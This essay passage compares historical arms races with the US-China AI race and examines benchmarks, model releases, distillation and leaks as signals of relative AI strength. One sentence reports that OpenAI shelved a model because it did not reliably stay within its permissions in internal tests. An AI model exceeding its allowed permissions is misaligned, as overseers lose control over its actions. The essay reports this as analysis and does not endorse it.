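Germany's naval minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, began the build-up in 1898. He thought that a large enough German fleet would make war too risky for Britain, even though he did not expect it to match the British navy. He also assumed that Britain would struggle to pay for a permanent lead and would not settle its quarrels with France and Russia. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made existing ones obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany could now compete in building the new type of ship without catching up in the old one.

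In 1909 the British Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme by ordering guns and armour in advance. It warned that Germany might have 17 of the new ships by spring 1912, almost as many as Britain. Tirpitz denied the speed-up, but Britain could not rely on his word. The British government had planned to start four ships that year but ordered eight. Germany had nine ships in service by spring 1912. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the larger programme, later wrote that the Admiralty's fears had not come true.

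In 1909, the early 1940s and 1960, the side that was ahead overrated its rival. This is the opposite of the mutual optimism that Blainey blamed for wars. Officials have reason to err on the side of fear, because underrating a rival may lose the race, while overrating it only wastes money. Armed services that want larger budgets have a further reason. Evidence that the rival is weaker than feared should slow the race, but in all three cases the government had by then already spent or promised much of the money.

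The eight ships showed Germany that Britain was willing to outbuild it. Britain paid for them partly with new taxes on the wealthy, while the German parliament rejected an inheritance tax in the same year. By 1912 Britain also had understandings with both France and Russia. Germany still added to its programme that year, and talks in Berlin failed because Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war, which Britain would not give. But the German government was now shifting money to the army, and in February 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept sixteen British battleships to ten German ones.

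This was the closest any of the four races came to a settlement based on what the rivals had learned about each other. It took about fifteen years, and neither side signed anything. It covered only ships, so it could not stop the two countries from going to war in August 1914 over a crisis that began in the Balkans.

### Experiments with races and leaderboards

Economists can run small races in a laboratory, where, unlike in history, they can repeat a race with different information. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Christopher Harris and John Vickers's well-known model of patent races, in which the leader spends more than the follower. In the experiment, leaders did not spend more than followers who were close behind, and the race did not become a monopoly as the gap widened.

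Later experiments have come closer to the theory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), pairs of players chose no effort, low effort or high effort in each round, knowing how far both had to go. In theory, players who are level should both work as hard as they can, while a player two or more steps behind should stop and let the leader win with little effort. Players worked hardest when they were level, and followers worked least. But players also wasted effort in unequal races, where the theory predicts no waste, so some followers probably kept going when they should have stopped.

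These players knew they could reach the finish, so a rival's progress was only bad news for them, yet it did not reliably make laggards quit. Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Damiano Silipo in which players could cooperate on research. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started unequal, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report a laboratory game about AI development in which players who fell behind tended to choose the faster and riskier option more often.

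*Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studied 57 contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete for prizes by making the most accurate predictions from a set of data. The contests averaged about $30,000 in prize money and 894 teams. A public leaderboard showed each team's score as soon as the team submitted an entry.

Teams that saw themselves falling behind were more likely to stop. For each standard deviation a team trailed the best score, the chance that its latest entry was its last rose by about 2.8 percentage points, though the gap made almost no difference among the top quarter of teams. After an entry raised the best score by a clear margin, total submissions fell by about 2%, but teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5% more.

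Every contest on Kaggle had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall used an economic model to estimate what would have happened without one. On average, the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%, mainly because it encouraged stronger players to keep working. In about a fifth of the contests, it made the best score worse. It increased submissions more when entries were expensive relative to the prize, and when the strongest players' scores varied a lot, so the lead changed often.

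They then tested the result with 220 students, divided at random into 44 contests of five. The students had ten days to solve a simple prediction problem for a $50 prize. Half the contests had a leaderboard, and these received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 in the others. Their best scores were also higher, though about the same number of students took part with and without a leaderboard. The effect would probably be smaller in a race where each attempt costs millions, because these contests had only five players and a task that cost little to attempt, so a student who fell behind could still hope to catch up.

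Other studies are less favourable to leaderboards. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2025) show that in a contest with a fixed deadline, public feedback can reduce the number of attempts and the expected quality of the winning one, and their laboratory results are largely consistent with this. *Relative feedback increases disparities in effort and performance in crowdsourcing contests* uses data from Topcoder, a platform for programming contests, and finds that showing people how they compare with others widens the gap between the best and worst contestants.

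A leaderboard can also mislead the teams at the top. Kaggle computes the public scores from one part of its test data and decides the winner on the rest. The two scores had a correlation of 0.99, yet the final public leader won in only 29 of the 57 contests, and one winner had ranked 54th on the public leaderboard. When many rivals are nearly tied, even a very accurate measure can rank the wrong one first.

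## What do benchmarks, releases and leaks reveal about relative strength in AI?

Kaggle's contestants all sent their entries to one scoreboard, and its organiser had no stake in who won. AI companies have dozens of scoreboards, and nobody makes them enter their best work. Outsiders judge these companies' strength mainly from the scores they publish on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the models they release (the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT), and leaks about models they have not released.

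Battles suggest four tests for how well benchmarks, releases and leaks reveal relative strength. A battle's result depends on real strength, and a weak army can't easily fake it. Both armies see the result and interpret it in much the same way, because both know who holds the town afterwards. The result also usually comes before either side has won the war.

### What a score measures

The simplest score is the percentage of tasks that a model completes correctly. It means little unless we know how hard the tasks are, since a weak student can outscore a good one by taking an easier exam. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, addresses this with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together.

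In the version that CAISI (2026) used, a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated model abilities and task difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of completing any task by ten. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, a new model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. V4 Pro scored 800 points, and GPT-5.5, from the American company OpenAI, scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro has an even chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 should complete it about 93% of the time.

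A score also depends on how the tester runs the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which examined a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, used a prompt that the company had written for mathematics questions. The model scored 5–10% lower without it.

### Three per cent or eight months?

On 5 October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by 3% on LiveBench, a benchmark that mixes questions, puzzles and other tasks. The gap on LiveBench had been about 15% early in the year and 9% in May, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that it was 6% in June. Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, which is 2.8% lower. Yet in May CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was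 about eight months behind the American frontier.

Bloomberg Intelligence and CAISI can both be right, because they compared different models five months apart and used different units. Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on one date, while CAISI measured how long ago an American model had been equally capable. To see how far the two measures can diverge, suppose one developer always stays eight months behind the leader, and both gain 460 points every eight months. They take the same test every four months. All its tasks are equally hard, and at the start the leader has a 50% chance of completing each one.

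| Month | Leader's score | Laggard's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7% | 43 |
| 4 | 79% | 21% | 58 |
| 8 | 93% | 50% | 43 |
| 12 | 98% | 79% | 19 |
| 16 | 99.5% | 93% | 6 |

The gap in scores grows and then almost vanishes, although the laggard is always eight months behind. By the end the test has saturated, meaning that both models complete nearly every task.

LiveBench's top score in October was 83.4, so the test was not saturated, and its organisers replace some questions over time. But a test with many easy questions can hide a large difference on the hard ones. Several of CAISI's mathematics tests had saturated by July. On one, a set of 58 school competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Anthropic's far stronger Claude Mythos Preview scored 95%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

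A percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts. V4 Pro's 800 points are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's rating, none of its predictions would change, but the gap would shrink to 20%. A lag in months avoids this problem, but it depends on how fast the leaders have been improving. The same 460-point gap would be sixteen months if the leaders had improved half as fast.

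Other estimates differ in which models they compare. The Next Web (2026) reports on Stanford's annual AI Index, which compared the best models from each country. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes a UK AI Security Institute study of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and measures the lag separately for Chinese models and for open-weight models.

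| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The Next Web, on the Stanford index | Best American and Chinese models, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's own results | V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI, using its own tests | V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| NDTV, on the UK study | Open-weight and closed models, mid-2026 | 4–7 months, against 6–10 for most of 2025 |
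| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

Stanford's 2.7% for March and Bloomberg Intelligence's 15% for early 2026 differ more than fivefold, even though both are percentages and cover roughly the same period. The estimates in months agree better. Most fall between four and eight months, apart from the figure based on DeepSeek's own results.

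Estimates differ more on the trend. CAISI's results in May showed the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts this with the index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, which showed a roughly constant gap. Bloomberg Intelligence reports that the gap shrank all year.

The Artificial Analysis index then moved sharply. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) notes that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September. At the start of September, the best open-weight model was only three points behind the leader, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the best Chinese model scored 47,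 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. American companies had released stronger models in between, but Artificial Analysis had also changed the tests in its index, which explains part of the difference.

### How a weaker model can get a strong score

Developers train models on text from the internet, which includes many public benchmarks, so a model may have memorized the answers to some questions. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real programming problems, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI's audit had found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

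CAISI's results give some idea of how much this could matter. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, seven points below GPT-5.5, but 44% on PortBench, 34 points below. The two tests were about equally hard for GPT-5.5, so difficulty doesn't easily explain why V4 Pro did so much worse on PortBench, which is private. But Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which isn't accused of copying American models, also scored lower on PortBench, with 60% against 79%. Training on the questions may therefore explain some of V4 Pro's 30-point drop, but probably not all of it, since models also differ in what they are good at.

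A developer can also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro covered benchmarks on which the model roughly matched American models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its own benchmarks before seeing any results, and on those V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8.

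When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* counts 30 on which K3 beat Opus 4.8 and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model. The British and American government institutes tested K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 never gained full control of the target system, while the American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. These tests are narrower than Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, so they show that K3's performance was uneven but don't show that Moonshot's numbers were false.

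American companies select their results too. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Arena ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. If all 27 versions had been equally good, luck in the voting would still have made the best score about two standard errors too high on average. Meta also entered a different version of Llama 4 from the one it released, and the released version ranked much lower.

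When developers can fake scores, rivals learn less even from honest ones. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has caught up with the leader. A developer that has caught up reports a matching score 90% of the time. If a developer that has not caught up could report one 60% of the time, a matching score raises the rival's estimate only to 60%. On a private test that a weaker developer would match only 10% of the time, the same score would raise it to 90%.

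The drawback of a private test is that the other side has to trust whoever runs it. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, describes CAISI as a key part of its work to "secure and advance American leadership in AI." Chinese officials can't check PortBench and have no particular reason to believe its results. The Decoder also suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. Public tests are open to everyone, including developers who want to train on them. Two sides in a battle don't face this choice, because each can count the dead and see who retreated without the other's permission.

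An organisation that belongs to neither government can avoid part of the problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, keeps some puzzles in its reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, private. On these, GPT-5.5 scored 79%, Opus 4.6 63% and V4 Pro 46%. The scores support CAISI's view that V4 Pro was well behind, although CAISI ran the test and the foundation is American.

The United States and China may read the same number differently. 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, retells the Bloomberg Intelligence report and calls American accusations of copying groundless. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) treats the 3% American lead as a sign that a widening group of Chinese developers is catching up. The Straits Times points out that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

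Disagreement in Washington is often about what benchmarks leave out. Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that benchmarks have consistently shown China behind, yet many Americans still believe it is winning or about to win. They point to its electricity, engineers and data, or to how widely people use its models. Qian thinks most of these matter little for building the best models. Unlike generals, who usually accept battles as a measure of strength, people in the AI race have not agreed on what would decide it.

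### Releases, and the models that outsiders never see

A release is harder to fake than a benchmark score, because thousands of people use the model for tasks that the developer has never seen. An open-weight release is the hardest to fake, because rivals can run the model on their own computers. CAISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 without relying on the companies' servers. Chinese developers release most of their best models openly, so they have shown their strength more fully than the leading American developers, whose models outsiders can usually use only through the company.

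Use by paying customers is also evidence of strength, but usage and revenue can favor different models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to many models, seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. But in an earlier count, from May to September 2025, closed models took 96% of the revenue. Customers may choose a model because it is cheap, so heavy use doesn't show that it is the strongest. V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven CAISI benchmarks.

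A release shows only what a developer is willing to let others use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* calls Mythos the first model to raise serious national security concerns. In late September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

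A leader that withholds its models looks weaker than it is. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese company builds an equally good one in October and releases it at once. The release dates are five months apart, but the real lead is nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Epoch AI's seven-month estimate of China's lag is too low for this reason, because American companies often keep their best models for months while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds about two months to the estimate.

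If leaders start holding their models back longer, the measured gap will shrink even if neither side's progress has changed. This may account for part of the narrowing in 2026. LiveBench could rank only the models its testers could access, so a stronger internal model at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have affected the 3%.

The leaders' caution also makes silence hard to interpret. A developer may delay a release because the model is dangerous or disappointing, or because the developer wants to keep its methods from rivals. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai postponed releases in late 2026 because it had lost access to advanced chips. From outside, a stronger company's safety delay and a weaker company's chip shortage can look the same. Slantchev expected strong states to reveal their strength and weak ones to hide it, but the leaders in AI have good reasons to hide some of theirs.

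The withheld models are also the most likely to matter. If a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, it may gain a large lead before its rivals see any evidence of it. In war, by contrast, both sides know when a battle has been fought, so a battle can't give one side a hidden advantage for months.

### Building a model and copying one

A strong release doesn't show how its developer made the model. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers, which is cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce such answers. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale, and several Chinese companies deny it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 16 million suspicious exchanges with its models, about 13 million of them by the Chinese company MiniMax, which concentrated on programming. In September it reported 151 million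 by Alibaba.

ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, of how much distillation helps Chinese AI companies. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the leading Chinese ones. Based on how models have improved with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this alone should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months, leaving a lag close to the one that Epoch AI measures. The evidence for the distillation estimate is thin, and other estimates vary a good deal.

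ChinaTalk thinks that distillation is only part of the advantage of following. It calls the whole advantage "drafting", after the way a cyclist riding behind the leader faces less wind. A follower can also buy training materials months later at a lower price, or adopt a method it knows has worked for someone else. Counting all of these effects, ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13–14 months behind without American progress to follow.

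tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore divide Chinese capability into what the country's own chips, researchers and data would produce and what it gets from the United States. For a user the distinction hardly matters, since a copied model can do the same work. For a rival trying to predict the race it matters a great deal. Copying can keep a laggard close behind the leader, but it can't easily carry it past, and a laggard that depends on copying will slow down if the leader does. The same release could therefore come from a rival that is about to overtake or from one that can only follow.

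The results give some support to the copying explanation. Chinese models are closest to American ones in programming, where a user can see the code and the steps a model took to write it. They are much further behind in finding and exploiting security flaws, where American companies block many requests and so leave fewer answers to copy. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in security. But attacking software is also harder than programming, so a model with less training would fall behind there anyway.

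By autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning and blocking suspicious users to make their models harder to copy. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that this had cut the data copiers could collect by 90–99%. If copying had saved Chinese companies six months, the gap should widen as they use up the data they already have. Tom's Hardware expected the lag to grow to as much as nine months, and the Artificial Analysis scores in November moved in that direction. But the United States had also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, so we can't yet tell which change did more.

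A developer that releases its best model may also help its rivals match it through distillation. An army that wins a battle, by contrast, shows the loser its strength without teaching the loser to fight as well. The more rivals can gain by copying, the less the leader wants to release, and the less everyone else can learn about the leader's strength.

### Leaks

Leaks often come months before a release. Developers don't control all of them, and some are about models that are never released. Four cases, two of them about OpenAI in 2024, can be compared with what came later.

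In July 2024 Reuters described an internal OpenAI project, Strawberry, which aimed to make models better at reasoning and able to do research on the internet by themselves. In September OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before it answers. It solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for OpenAI's previous leading model. OpenAI released a tool for research on the internet in February 2025. The Reuters report was right about the direction of the work, but gave outsiders little idea how strong the result would be.

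Later in 2024, The Verge expected OpenAI to release another model, Orion, by December, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the story as fake news. In November, The Information reported that Orion had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over its predecessor. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 at the end of February 2025, and the company's smaller reasoning models beat it on many mathematics and coding tests. The Information's report of disappointing progress was closer to the truth than The Verge's release date or Altman's denial.

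A leak from China was less reliable. In January 2026 The Information reported that DeepSeek would release V4 in February, and that V4 had done better at coding than the Claude and GPT models in the company's internal tests. V4 came out in April. CAISI's overall estimate put it level with GPT-5, which was five months old when the story was published, and it scored below Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The employees who leaked the results may have reported them accurately, but a leak about a company's own tests has the same weaknesses as the tests.

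In March 2026 Fortune found a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally left open to the public. The draft described an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, as much better than the company's existing models, especially at programming and cybersecurity. CAISI's later results support this description. Mythos Preview scored 80.1% on PortBench and 65.6% on a set of hacking challenges, while Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time of the leak, scored 60% and 46%. The leak therefore gave rivals an accurate warning about a model they could not test themselves.

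These four cases make leaks look more reliable than they are, because I can only compare a report with a model that its developer eventually showed. Nobody can check a story about a training run that a company abandoned. An accidental leak is probably more trustworthy than a deliberate one, and a report of failure more trustworthy than a report of success, since companies seeking investors gain little by spreading bad news. But bad news can still be useful to someone. A Chinese company that complains of a chip shortage may hope to persuade the United States that its export controls have gone far enough, and officials who favour the controls may want people to think the controls work.

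Against the four tests, the three signals compare with a battle as follows.

| Signal | Does it depend on real strength? | Can a weak side fake it? | Do both sides see it and read it alike? | Does it arrive before the contest is decided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | Yes, with some luck | Hardly | Both see it, and they usually agree who won | Usually |
| Benchmark | Yes on hard, unseen tasks, but little once the test saturates | Partly, by training on the questions or choosing which scores to publish | Everyone sees public scores, but each side may distrust the other's private tests | Soon after a release, but often not at all for withheld models |
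| Release | Yes, though some of the strength may come from copying | With difficulty, because users bring their own tasks | Both can use it, but they disagree about how much the developer copied | Sometimes months late, and some models never appear |
| Leak | Only loosely | Easily | Both can read it, but few can check it | Often the earliest of the three |

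## Have AI rivals lowered their expectations when the evidence arrived?

A battle brings a settlement closer only if it changes what the two sides expect. If benchmarks and releases change expectations in the same way, people who had claimed a large lead in AI should have claimed a smaller one after a rival released a strong model. To check this, we need to know what they said before and after the release, and what spending and policy decisions they then made.

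AI rivals' expectations can fall in three ways that are easy to confuse. Rivals may lower their estimate of their present lead, lower their estimate of their chance of winning the prize, or become less willing to race, and so spend less and take fewer risks. In Blainey's account of war, the estimated chance of winning has to fall.

A much smaller lead need not mean a much smaller chance of winning. Suppose a company cuts its estimate of its lead from 30 months to six, and the lead will change before the race ends by a random amount that follows a bell curve centered on zero. If the race has years to run and the standard deviation is 24 months, the company's chance of winning falls from about 89% to 60%. If the finish is near and the standard deviation is only six months, the chance falls from almost 100% to 84%.

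A smaller chance of winning can also make a side race harder. Economists often model a race as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effective effort. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and each unit the leader spends is as effective as four spent by the laggard. If both know this, each does best by spending 16, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning. If they discover that their spending is equally effective, each does best by spending 25 and has an even chance. The former leader now spends more, although its expected gain after spending falls from 64 to 25. In the earlier war examples, the cost of fighting was fixed, so a lower chance of winning could only make a side more willing to settle.

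### Eric Schmidt changes his mind

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who has advised the US government on AI, has publicly revised his estimate of the American lead. He once told Bloomberg that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China, which he said was "an eternity" in his world, according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*. Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* reports that he made the same claim at the AI Expo for National Competitiveness in Washington in May 2024.

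By November Eric Schmidt thought the United States was falling behind, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported from a Harvard forum. He explained the change in another Bloomberg interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. He had been convinced that China was two to two and a half years behind, but Chinese companies had just released models, including Alibaba's Qwen, that rivalled the best American ones. He had never thought this possible, and he said he had been wrong. A few weeks later he said that China had caught up within six months, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*.

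Schmidt stated his old estimate, named the evidence against it and admitted the error, which few people in this debate have done. He may have overcorrected, however. Epoch AI's measurements put China's lag below his first estimate and above his second. He also counted things other than models, such as China's electricity supply and its subsidies for AI companies, which are better evidence about the future than about the present lead.

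He gave no probability that the United States would win, and he was no less keen to race. He told the Harvard audience that the first country to build an AI as capable as a human would gain a "very, very profound advantage", and that a lead of a few months could grow. He also complained that the United States, unlike China, does not deliberately over-invest in key industries.

Schmidt had given similar advice when his estimates were different. In 2020 he warned that China would lead the world in AI unless the United States spent billions of dollars more on research (Vanian, 2020, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*). In May 2024, when he thought the United States was years ahead, he warned that regulating too early could damage its competitiveness. His estimate of the lead seems to have had little influence on how hard he wanted the country to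 race.

### DeepSeek's R1

When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, some experts put the American lead at three years or more (Chow 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests and cost much less to use. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser until that month, later told PBS that R1 had surprised the world to a considerable extent.

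The stock market gives a rough measure of the surprise. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, lost 17% of its value, or $589 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, this was the largest one-day loss ever for any company, and the Nasdaq index fell by 3.1%. Share prices respond only to the part of the news that investors had not expected, so if investors had already given such news a one in five chance, the full effect on Nvidia would have been about 21%.

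But the surprise for investors seems to have been about how much AI developers need to spend, rather than who would win. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) attributes the fall to doubts about heavy spending on AI infrastructure. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race, so investors who had learned only that the race was closer might have expected it to sell more. The fall makes sense if investors thought that developers could now build good models with fewer chips. If so, they soon changed their minds, since Nvidia's shares reached a new high in June.

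Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's estimate that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million. The estimate assumed a rental price for the chips and, as DeepSeek said, left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over a billion dollars on servers. Both figures could be right, since the first covers a single training run and the second covers the company's servers. Observers who compared the $5.6 million with an American company's whole budget greatly overestimated how efficient DeepSeek was.

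Some American executives suspected that DeepSeek had more advanced chips than it admitted. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older for much less money, though not the tiny fraction people were quoting. He thought this was roughly what to expect from the steady fall in training costs, and that it made export controls more important.

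Most of these explanations were partly true, but they let observers keep different beliefs. The arguments about accounting and hidden chips imply that R1 cost more than it seemed to, but not that it was less capable. If DeepSeek relied on copying, the lead had still shrunk, but there was reason to think that DeepSeek could not overtake. An observer could therefore admit that China was closer than they had thought and still expect the United States to win by as comfortable a margin as before.

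OpenAI's Sam Altman largely took this position. A few days after the market fell, he told Reddit users that OpenAI would keep producing better models but with a smaller lead than in previous years. Meanwhile, American companies spent more. Within two weeks Alphabet, Google's parent company, said it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, up from about $52 billion the year before. In April the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, though it relaxed the rule that summer.

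After R1, several well-informed people lowered their estimates of the present lead, but none of those quoted here gave a lower chance of winning, and the willingness to race did not fall. It is less clear whether R1 increased that willingness, because OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres, days before the market fell, and the large technology companies were probably planning to spend more anyway.

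### OpenAI's code red

The alarm at OpenAI in late 2025 concerned another American company, so export controls and national pride had little to do with it. Google had reacted with similar alarm after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, declaring a "code red", an emergency in which staff put other work aside. Its co-founder Sergey Brin later returned full-time, and in 2023 the company merged its two AI divisions.

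By December 2024 OpenAI was the leading AI company. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that demand for ChatGPT was growing so fast that OpenAI complained of a shortage of computing power. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which took first place on several popular leaderboards. Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July, while visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen slightly in November.

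In a leaked memo to staff, Altman conceded that Google had been doing "excellent work recently in every aspect" and said he expected "rough vibes", as eWeek's *OpenAI Braces for Turbulence as Google Surges* reports. On 1 December he declared a code red, which the company said would last eight weeks. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping and, to a lesser extent, AI agents to concentrate on ChatGPT. It had been counting on those products to help it break even by 2030.

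The memo is better evidence of Altman's beliefs than a public statement would be, because he was admitting a weakness to people who could check it. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and his co-authors that such openness was remarkable. But a chief executive who wants his staff to work harder has a reason to exaggerate the threat.

Altman accepted that OpenAI's lead had shrunk, and perhaps vanished in places, but not that OpenAI was less likely to win. He called the economic difficulties temporary. His code red memo also promised a model that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). OpenAI released the model on 11 December as GPT-5.2 and claimed that it beat all existing models by a substantial margin (Kahn, 2025). The same day, Altman said that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared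 (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 After 'Code Red' Push To Counter Google's Gemini 3*).

OpenAI became more willing to race on its main product, but some of the added effort came from moving people off other work, so its total effort may not have changed much. The alarm also did not produce GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said the model had been in development for months and the extra staff had only helped with the launch.

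OpenAI also had some reason to be more optimistic about the goal after Gemini 3. Google said that part of the improvement came from pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous amount of data. Many people in the industry had thought pre-training had little more to offer, and there were rumours that OpenAI's own large runs that year had disappointed. Google's success suggested that Google knew how to do something OpenAI did not, but also that it could be done. Choi's firm drew the same inferences when its rival passed an intermediate stage.

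### Chinese models and Washington's response in 2026

In the summer of 2026 Chinese companies released one strong model after another. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. Within hours K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's ranking of AI coding tools. Alibaba previewed a new Qwen model the same month. Chow wrote that the American lead had shrunk from years to months and now seemed to be weeks. Alibaba owns his newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, as the article disclosed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told him that nobody truly knew what was going on.

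Commentators mostly accepted that K3 was strong but disagreed about the lesson. Malay Mail's *This is how you lose* (2026) collects several reactions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House and opposes most regulation of technology, blamed politicians for blocking data centres and proposing that a federal agency approve powerful models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, said that K3 was not just a copy of American models. The investor Gavin Baker thought K3 might be bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for almost every other company. Constantin's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, while Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, questioned the trillion dollars American companies were spending.

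Sacks came closest to lowering his estimate of America's chance of winning, but he warned only that the country would lose the race if it kept adding rules he already opposed. American developers had their own reasons to agree with him. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* cites a columnist who called China's progress a "gift" to them because it supported their case against regulation. Praise for K3 from an American company is therefore less surprising than it looks.

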